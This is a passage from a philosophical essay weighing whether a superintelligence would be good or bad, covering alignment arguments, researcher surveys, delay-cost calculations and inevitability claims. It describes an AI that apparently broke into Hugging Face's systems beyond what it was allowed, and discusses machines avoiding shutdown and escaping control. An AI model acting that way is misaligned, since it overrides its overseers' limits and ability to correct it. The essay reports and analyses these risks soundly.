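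The remaining option is to give the machine good aims, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue nobody can do with present methods. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's answers score well, rather than writing its aims into it as they would write an instruction into an ordinary program. They mostly can't tell from the numbers why it answers as it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process with evolution. Our ancestors survived by eating energy-rich food, but evolution gave them a taste for sweetness rather than a concern for calories. The difference hardly mattered until people invented calorie-free sweeteners, which they now buy deliberately. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly acquire a taste for something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. Once it had the power to make things that its training never included, it might satisfy that taste in ways that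 weren't helpful. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book's central claim that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

The worry that a superintelligence would not pursue human happiness has held up better than the worry that it could not recognize it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once proposed that engineers should train machines to recognize human happiness, for example in smiling faces, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill all the space it could reach with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Magical Categories* he quotes Hibbard's reply that nobody should assume a machine too crude to make distinctions that people find trivial. Hibbard was right about this, since present AI can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of one.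 But a machine can recognize a difference that has no bearing on its goals, just as a con man may know very well what would make his victims happy and still not try to bring it about.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect some mismatch between what engineers train for and what they get, but a much weaker reason to be certain that the mismatch would kill everyone. Unlike evolution, engineers can test an AI, find out what went wrong and train it again. Evolution also succeeded in some ways, since most people love their children.

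Yudkowsky and Soares think that corrections work only while an AI is too weak to resist them, and that people would get no second attempt after a superintelligence went wrong. This is the hardest part of the argument to judge, because it depends on whether lessons from weaker systems would hold for much stronger ones. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that speed also matters. If AI took twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it, engineers would see many intermediate systems fail and could study each one, but if it took a week, nobody would have time to learn much. Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that a superintelligence built with present methods might kill everyone, but a considerably weaker case that it would.

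### Whether a wiser machine would be kinder

Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational agent would act morally. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might make machines more moral as well as more intelligent. Müller observes that anyone who argues that superintelligence would be dangerous has to assume this won't happen.

Bostrom replies with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, and Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning. A machine could likewise be brilliant at planning but lack whatever else makes an agent moral. It might also have moral beliefs that its other goals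 outweighed. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) notes that Bostrom's book relies here on the possibility of a machine having final goals too strong and stable for anything to override.

This reply works partly because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense. A superintelligence would far exceed people in almost every field, including moral philosophy. It would surely understand the case against killing everyone, and if it could question everything else, it could presumably question its own goals, but it might still keep them. People know that evolution shaped them to have children, yet many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood something. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behave about as well as other professors, which offers little support for Kant's hope.

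Even if fulfilled, Kant's hope would also be less comforting than it sounds. A morally superior machine might decide that chickens' lives matter more than our wish to eat them, or side with the successionists. People who relied on its moral judgment would have to live with some decisions they hated.

### Whether the pessimists are projecting

Another common objection is that pessimists project human drives onto machines. People seek power and fear death because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and no machine has that history. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument.

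Bostrom accepts the point about history but thinks it makes machines less predictable, not safer. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers showing monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, whose artists assumed that an alien would find a woman attractive. Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to have human feelings. He says that hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, but people do it to avoid getting into trouble. A machine could likewise avoid being switched off because of the consequences, without having a drive to survive.

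This answers the objection about fear and ambition, but Bostrom still assumes that the machine would have a fairly stable goal and pursue it for a long time in new situations. A system that only answers questions may have no such goal. That possibility is less reassuring than it once was, because companies now build AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Bostrom also guessed in 2012 that a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That now looks doubtful, because current AI learns from huge amounts of human writing and picks up many human habits of thought, and it is unclear how anyone would train it to care only about paperclips. The paperclip machine is therefore probably a poor forecast, but a machine with human-like motives and no rivals could be dangerous too, since dictators also have human motives.

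### Whether such machines are near

Many sceptics, Marcus among them, object mainly to the predicted timing, and Müller reports a dispute about whether present research leads towards superintelligence at all. If the sceptics are right, people have longer to learn how to control a superintelligence, but if nobody learned, a catastrophe in 2060 would be no better than one in 2030. Müller thinks that believers in the singularity have not examined their assumptions in enough detail, but he accepts that a risk this large deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely.

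The sceptics' doubts count against emergency measures, which may be wasteful if the emergency is fifty years away. They count much less against research on control, because nobody knows how long that research will take.

### What the break-in at Hugging Face shows

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case that supports part of the pessimists' argument. While pursuing a task people had set it, the AI gained access to Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not intended. This is roughly what Bostrom's second thesis predicts. Crowcroft may be right to blame incompetent engineers, but a good safety plan would not depend on engineers always being competent.

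The break-in is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. OpenAI was able to shut the AI down, so it did not successfully resist correction. The break-in also doesn't show that the AI had a bad final goal, because excessive zeal in the task people had set would explain it equally well and may be easier to train away. Nor does an escape from a badly isolated test show whether a much more capable machine could escape from a well-isolated one.

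Optimists can also draw some encouragement from the episode, because it suggests that AI may fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, which would give people a chance to learn. But a company racing its competitors may prefer to fix only the specific flaw and carry on.

### Whether a safe superintelligence would be welcome

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would welcome a superintelligence if somebody proved that it would never harm people or escape their control. Glendinning would presumably still reject it, because the people who depended on it could not understand it. Kaczynski would still object that its contented owners had nothing difficult left to do.

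In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) studied a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now leads. The institute warns that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would "disempower and wipe out humanity", but Oldenburg and Papyshev think the statement also treats one with the right aims as a powerful force for good. Müller calls both optimists like Kurzweil and pessimists like Bostrom "technophiles", because they expect technology to develop quickly and bring mostly welcome changes. The investor Marc Andreessen blurs the distinction between such pessimists and people who oppose technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that in his 2023 manifesto for faster technology, he tends to dismiss people who urge caution as Luddites.

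Until such a proof exists, technophile pessimists and neo-Luddites can support the same policy. Both would stop a company that planned to build a superintelligence next year. They would disagree only once a proof was found, so if a proof is impossible, they would never disagree about what to do. The proof would also have to cover everyone's safety, because a machine could be safe for its owners and terrible for everyone else.

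### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky has argued both that the singularity would be good and that it would be bad. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", written as a teenager, he said he had had enough of disease, old age and dictatorship, among other things, and urged people to bring the singularity about as soon as possible. He assumed in those years that if anything was truly right, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it. In 2000 he founded his institute to help build one. By 2023 he was calling in *Time* for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, and the 2025 book calls for an international ban.

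His values changed much less than his verdict. He still thinks that death is an evil and that technology could give people a far better future. He mainly changed his mind about machines, having begun with something like Kant's hope that intelligence brings benevolence and later rejected it. Someone who hates death and shares that hope has good reason to hurry, but if they lose the hope, they should want to wait until somebody knows how to make a machine benevolent.

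People who welcome a singularity and people who dread it therefore sometimes care about the same things. Max More and Yudkowsky both want to end ageing, so repeating More's case against death would not change Yudkowsky's mind. He would need a good reason to think that the machines would be safe. A reliable way to give machines good aims might bring him back to his original view, but it would not address Glendinning's objections.

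## Weighing good against bad outcomes, and who may accept the risk

A singularity might end ageing or it might end humanity, so judging it overall means weighing one possibility against the other. This is possible without detailed predictions, just as a novice who can't foresee a chess grandmaster's moves can still know the grandmaster will win. But we still need some idea of whether the result will be better or worse than the alternative.

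We don't even know whether a singularity would be good or bad overall. The extreme outcomes are fairly easy to judge but much harder to assign probabilities to. A world where machines have killed everyone, for example, is terrible for people whatever the machines do afterwards.

People who have no idea whether a singularity would be good or bad overall have a reason to wait, as long as waiting brings knowledge and the losses from waiting aren't too great. A woman who finds an unlabelled bottle of pills doesn't know whether they would help or harm her, so the sensible thing is to have them tested. Complete ignorance would justify indifference to whether a singularity happens only if people had to choose now and could learn nothing more.

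### What researchers expect

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest of four surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys ask about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most accounts of a singularity include such machines, though they might arrive without one.

In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave these machines a 20% chance of being extremely good for humanity in the long run, a 25% chance of being "on balance good", a 10% chance of being "on balance bad", and a 5% chance of being extremely bad, for example by causing extinction. Half of the researchers gave the argument for Good's intelligence explosion no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct.

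By 2023 the sample had grown to 2,778 researchers, and AI Impacts found few who were confidently optimistic or pessimistic. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So the typical researcher expects a good outcome but takes the possibility of disaster seriously.

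The latest survey dates from December 2024, although its results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high estimates. About a quarter gave 25% or more. These estimates cover more than extinction, and might include a future in which people lived comfortably but had no say over anything.

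Researchers who accept such a risk disagree about whether to slow down. When asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

These figures may not represent researchers as a whole. Only 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. In 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. Selection can have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, before they had heard any of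 the speakers.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that one version of the extinction question drew a median of 10%, while others drew 5%. The version with the higher figure asked about people losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the answer should have been lower, if anything. The latest survey contains a larger inconsistency. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. A 56-year gap between two such similar questions suggests that the researchers don't have firm beliefs about the timing.

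A smaller, more recent poll had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. In the survey, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. The two figures can both be correct because the second also counts researchers who favoured stopping.

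Experts who give numbers for the risk don't claim to have measured it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. The surveys are good evidence that informed people don't regard the risk as negligible, but we can't tell from them whether it is 3% or 30%.

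### What the public expects and wants

The American public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

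Someone who says "somewhat likely" may mean one chance in ten, so the 53% should not be read as a forecast. People who thought machines would probably kill them would surely behave differently. But someone can like a chatbot and still fear superintelligence.

Polls about policy can group together people who want different things. The AI Policy Institute found that 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. This figure combines people who want a safety inspection with people who want the whole industry to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asked a more specific question in autumn 2025. It found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would belong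 to the first of these two groups, and Glendinning probably to the second.

The polls suggest that most Americans have not agreed to the risk of a singularity. They matter more to the question of who may take that risk than to whether a singularity would be bad, which doesn't depend on popular belief.

### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end death, and that going more slowly would make success more likely. A year's delay would then mean about 62 million more deaths, the number of people who now die each year. Each percentage point of extinction risk would mean about 82 million deaths on average, which is 1% of the 8.2 billion people alive. So a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points (62/82).

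That isn't much. Someone who put the risk at 10% would only need to believe that another year of safety research could lower it to about 9.2%. But the same calculation limits how long people should wait. During ten years of waiting, 620 million people would die, while removing a 10% risk entirely would save an expected 820 million. After about 13 years, more people would have died waiting than the delay could be expected to save, even if it removed the whole risk.

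The calculation depends on four assumptions, each of which can be changed: success would save everyone at once, each death counts equally, only people alive now matter, and nothing else important happens during the delay.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Success ends all death | 0.76 points |
| Success prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| Launching now carries a 50% risk of extinction | 0.38 points |
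| Success gives each person only 20 extra years | 0.25 points |
| People born over the next century count too | 0.29 points |
| Other dangers, which success would remove, carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.86 points |

If a launch would probably kill everyone, delaying it loses fewer lives, because the launch had only an even chance of saving anyone. The figure for 20 extra years compares years of life. A person who dies during the delay loses 20 years, whereas the average person would lose about 60 in an extinction, the 40 she had left plus the 20 she would have gained. The figure for the next century includes future births at about 130 million a year, or 13 billion in total, so each percentage point of risk adds 130 million expected lives lost.

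Most of these changes make delay easier to justify. The last one makes it harder, and it matters more if a nuclear war or an engineered plague is likely soon. The most important number is how much safer a year's delay would make the launch, and none of these changes provides it. A cut of one percentage point in the risk seems easy to believe if researchers used the year well, but the delay would save nobody if they learned nothing without more powerful systems to study.

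### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a more elaborate calculation of this kind. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her immediately, but without it she will die anyway. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%.

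The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The 97% also assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people instead value each year 3% less than the one before, which is the middle rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit in the simple model falls to about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. That is still a far higher risk than most people would accept. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

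He then lets people choose when to launch. Waiting makes AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is short, typically less than ten years. Very fast safety research favours an early launch because the risk soon falls to an acceptable level, and very slow research does too because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when the pace of research is between these extremes.

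Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system and can test it. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan is sensible if the system can be studied safely, but the pause would not prevent harm from an AI that escaped during testing.

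The model's results also depend on medical progress that doesn't need superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, Bostrom says it might make sense to wait fifty years, since most people would live to see the launch anyway. He thinks weaker AI is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because drugs have to go through long trials. But similar trials could delay a superintelligence's cures, so people with only a few years left, who seem to have the best reason to hurry, might gain nothing from an earlier launch.

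Bostrom's conclusions have angered people who fear the race he seems to encourage. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's model implies that a man his age should be more willing to gamble than a student, but the risk is an input to the model, and Häggström evidently thinks it is very high.

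### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" reached a very different conclusion by counting the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled other stars. Every second of delay in getting there loses a vast number of possible lives. Bostrom argued that safety still matters more than haste, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it.

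He calculated that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, which would be as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. The later one, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. When Bostrom posted it online, he warned that he had set aside the analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity's future, which would matter to any overall verdict. In a reply in the discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

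Counting only existing people and giving possible people full weight both lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. If only existing people matter, it would be no worse for humanity to end after we die than to continue, and hardly anyone believes that. But someone who gave possible people full weight could allow ten million years of ordinary deaths, more than 600 trillion at the present rate, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. That is troubling because real people would die for the sake of possible people who, if they were never born, would not know they had missed anything.

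A compromise seems more reasonable than either. Most people care whether their grandchildren's generation exists and has a good life, even if they don't care about filling the galaxy. Giving some weight to the next century cuts the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay from 0.76 points to 0.29. So someone who finds "Astronomical Waste" absurd can still have good reason to wait considerably longer than Bostrom recommends in his later paper.

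### Jonas and the prophecies of doom

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could decide humanity's fate, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. He would therefore have refused to judge a singularity by averaging its possible outcomes. He thought that evolution can survive its mistakes because it works in small steps, while modern technology takes huge steps that may leave no time for correction. He also thought that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. For that reason, he held that a statesman may risk everything to prevent a disaster, but never just to make life better.

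Under this rule, the dispute with Bostrom depends on whether ending ageing is a rescue or an improvement. It is plainly a rescue for an old woman with heart disease, but it looks more like an improvement for humanity, since humanity has survived for some 300,000 years although all its members die. Bostrom's patient has no future without the operation, but humanity may have a long future. Jonas also doubted that endless life would be bliss, because a world without death would have little room for children.

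More's objection to Joy, that delay has victims too, also applies to Jonas. A pause would doom people who died during it of diseases a superintelligence could have cured. It could also doom humanity, for instance if only a superintelligence could have stopped an engineered plague. Jonas's rule doesn't help us choose between pausing and going ahead when there are predictions of doom for both.

The rule also needs a test for which predictions of disaster to take seriously. If any frightening prediction were enough to stop a project, nobody could do anything new. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. The risk from AI is different, because the median AI researcher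 puts it at 10% and nobody has comparable evidence against it.

Jonas's rule is therefore too crude to replace the arithmetic, but it is a useful correction because the estimates of benefit and harm are guesses. People who wait too long can still change their minds, though too late for those who have died in the meantime, whereas launching too early may kill everyone.

### Whether a few may gamble for everyone

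A gamble that is good on average still needs somebody's permission. Bostrom's comparison with surgery illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. A surgeon who operates without asking does wrong even if the odds were good, the patient recovers, and a rational patient would have agreed. With superintelligence, all 8.2 billion people would face the risk at once.

International Business Times reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on giving AI good values, wrote the same week that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, the expected death toll is more than 820 million. No law would allow a company to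 run a chemical plant that its own safety staff thought had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in town, however useful the chemicals were.

Developers could fairly reply that nobody can live without imposing risks on others. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians without asking them first. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that imposing a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits those exposed. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, many of them drive too, and they can vote for lower speed limits. Drivers also carry insurance to compensate the people they injure. A gamble with extinction is vastly larger and has hardly any of these features. Nobody could compensate the victims, and most of the people exposed have no say over it.

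A launch might also be a good bet for some people and a bad one for others. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from haste than the young and comfortable. With the 3% discount, his simple model implies that someone who expects to live five more years should accept a risk of up to about 87%, while someone who expects to live seventy more should accept only about 31%. A launch with a 50% risk would then be in the first person's interest but against the second's. Averaging across people hides this difference because one person's gain offsets another's loss.

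The people making the decision also differ from the average person. Bostrom notes that some may want superintelligence sooner for profit or glory. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. If so, those who would profit from a launch are badly placed to decide for everyone else, even if they are sincere.

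The old woman with heart disease has a serious objection, which is that she did not consent to the delay. If everyone has a veto over the launch, it seems she should have one over the pause. One reply is that stopping a dangerous rescue is different from killing the person who needed it. A hospital doesn't wrong a patient by refusing to make a drug that would save her if making it might poison the city. This seems right, but her interests still count. People who demand a delay owe her an honest account of what they expect to learn from it, and should support the medical research that could help her in the meantime.

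Unanimous consent is impossible, since 8.2 billion people will not all agree to proceed or to wait. The realistic alternative is a public decision made by people who answer to those at risk. Developers don't gain the public's consent by saying, as they often do, that a less careful rival would go ahead if they stopped. That claim is about whether anyone can prevent the gamble.

Such a decision would need a limit on the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than extinction. Even so, IDM says a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks. The experts thought AI users and the general public were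 most vulnerable to the risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

Officials may be less comfortable with the gamble than their governments' policies suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in exchange for global leadership in AI. The sample is small and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, but national security specialists do not usually object to national power.

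A national vote would still leave most of the world out. Nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and China, which has about 17%. If both governments approved a launch after a free and well-informed public debate, almost four-fifths of the people whose lives were at stake would have had no say.

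## The argument that it cannot be prevented

Asking who may approve a launch assumes that somebody could refuse one. Many people doubt this, including some who dread a singularity and some who long for it. They think a singularity will come anyway, a view that can be called the inevitability claim.

"Inevitable" can mean at least three different things here:

- A law of history makes the singularity certain. Kurzweil believes this.
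- People will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, as long as research continues. Bostrom has conjectured this.
- Rivals will not all hold back, so somebody will build it. Vinge argued this.

These claims need different evidence, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, a world government could end the rivalry that Vinge relied on, but it could not prevent a singularity that followed from a law of history.

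Claims of inevitability also differ in confidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes a strong version, in which AI is certain to transform human life, from a weak version, in which it will probably do so. It counts Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman as believers in the strong version and Bostrom in the weak one. The weak version is much easier to defend, but it gives opponents of a singularity no reason to stop trying to prevent one. If a singularity is 80% likely, there is still a 20% chance of avoiding it, and the 80% estimate may already be based on the assumption that opponents will do very little.

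### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. Any one method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, and levels off when engineers have exhausted its potential. By then they have usually found another method, which starts a new S-curve. Kurzweil thinks these curves, placed end to end, form an exponential curve.

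Kurzweil's best example is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. Engineers replaced electromechanical machines with relays, then with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of computing fell through every change. The computing a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink flat chips by 2019 and to start building chips in three dimensions.

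He then extended the pattern to technology in general, and back to the first living cells. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate in 2000.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. He put the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion calculations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. They did so in 2012, only two years late. He also expected $1,000 to buy that capacity by about 2023. In 2023, the best graphics card for home computers cost about $1,600 and did roughly 80 trillion standard calculations a second, about 1/250 of his figure, although it was several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. He acknowledged that fast hardware would not be enough without the right software.

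The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks the whole sequence is one larger S-curve and that we are somewhere near its middle. It is hard to tell who is right, because the first part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Suppose two quantities start at 1. One doubles every year, while the other grows at almost the same rate at first but can never exceed 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, too close to tell apart. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after twenty the first has passed a million while the second is at 999.

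People who fit S-curves make mistakes too. Fisher and Severini report that Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. They also describe a much older exponential forecast by the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 how quickly coal output was doubling and went on to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

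Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model, which shows what his law depends on. He assumes that knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to computing power, and that computing power is proportional to that knowledge. If *W* is the knowledge, its rate of growth is then *k* × *W*, where *k* is a constant, and this produces an exponential. But suppose the rate is *k* × *W*<sup>*a*</sup> instead. The result depends on *a*:

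- If *a* is 1, as Kurzweil assumes, knowledge grows exponentially.
- If *a* is ½, because each discovery makes the next one harder, knowledge eventually grows only with the square of time.
- If *a* is 2, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date.

Only the last case contains a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Kurzweil concedes that his own curve has no break in it, and says that the change would merely look like a break to people with present-day minds. (He also has a faster version, in which spending on computers grows exponentially as well, but that curve has no break either.)

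Some evidence suggests that discoveries get harder. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. Progress continued because countries kept hiring more researchers. AI might supply far more of them, so the finding doesn't rule out an explosion, but it does show that the curves rise because people pay for the research. Kurzweil himself wrote that every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". If the growth depends on what investors and engineers decide, it isn't a law that holds regardless of their decisions.

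### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. It does not depend on extrapolating a curve, and it does not predict a date. He points out that we may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but still know where she will be after five hours, because she will have arrived. Similarly, research funding may determine which technologies come first without changing which ones people eventually have.

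He gives a good reason for this. Even a technology that everyone neglects becomes easier to develop as other fields advance, until a tiny effort is enough. Suppose that a dangerous AI costs $10 billion to train today, and that better chips and methods halve the cost every year. It would cost about $10 million after ten years and about $10,000 after twenty. Governments can monitor a few enormous data centres, but they couldn't monitor everyone who could afford to train an AI at that price. So a ban that covered only the training would probably fail eventually. A lasting ban would also have to slow the fall in costs, perhaps by controlling the few factories that make the most advanced chips, which would make it far more expensive for everyone else.

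Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to develop even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though other research continued. Supporters of a permanent ban hope for the second outcome, so an argument that uses the conjecture to prove such a ban must fail assumes what it is meant to prove.

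The conjecture would also hold if the singularity came in the year 5000, so it is not an argument against waiting a century. Bostrom notes that people who obtain a capability may never use it. This is less reassuring for superintelligence than for most inventions, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might act without anyone deciding to use it.

### Whether a singularity is possible

Bostrom's conjecture covers only possible technologies, and Vinge's claim has a similar condition: "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Vinge took seriously two critics who thought it couldn't happen. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer that manipulates symbols doesn't understand them. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computation could reach.

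Searle's argument does little to rule out a singularity, because even if he is right, a machine that understood nothing in his sense might still design a better machine. Penrose's argument matters more, because it implies a limit on what machines can do. AI's recent successes in mathematics make that limit harder to believe in, but they don't refute him, since he could say that these proofs needed no special insight.

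Vinge's doubt about the computing power of single neurons came from a workshop in 1992. If neurons are as powerful as some participants suspected, the computers of that time might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, engineers would close it around 2058. The shortfall would prevent a singularity only if progress in hardware stopped first, which Vinge expected if nobody could automate the design of better chips.

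A more pressing doubt now is whether self-improvement would stall. The economics writer Noah Smith summarises this dispute in a November 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI's research skill grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries. The technologist Ramez Naam expects diminishing returns, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though Smith points out that METR relied on data the public can't check.

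In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an ordinary commercial AI to train as large a language model as it could. It did the whole job from one instruction, and when he asked for a better model, it tried various improvements with some success. The model was nowhere near as good as the AI that had made it. So AI can already carry out many of the steps in Good's chain, but the chain won't lead to a singularity if each successor is worse than the last. Conitzer thinks the commercial AI had very little computing power to work with, and that the leading companies can give their own systems far more. He still allows that self-improvement may stall.

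Some sceptics reject long-range forecasting altogether. Fisher and Severini mention the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated the effects of AI. If long-range forecasts are as unreliable as he thinks, nobody can know that a singularity is inevitable or that it is impossible, so this scepticism gives little reassurance to people who fear one.

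### Vinge's argument from competition

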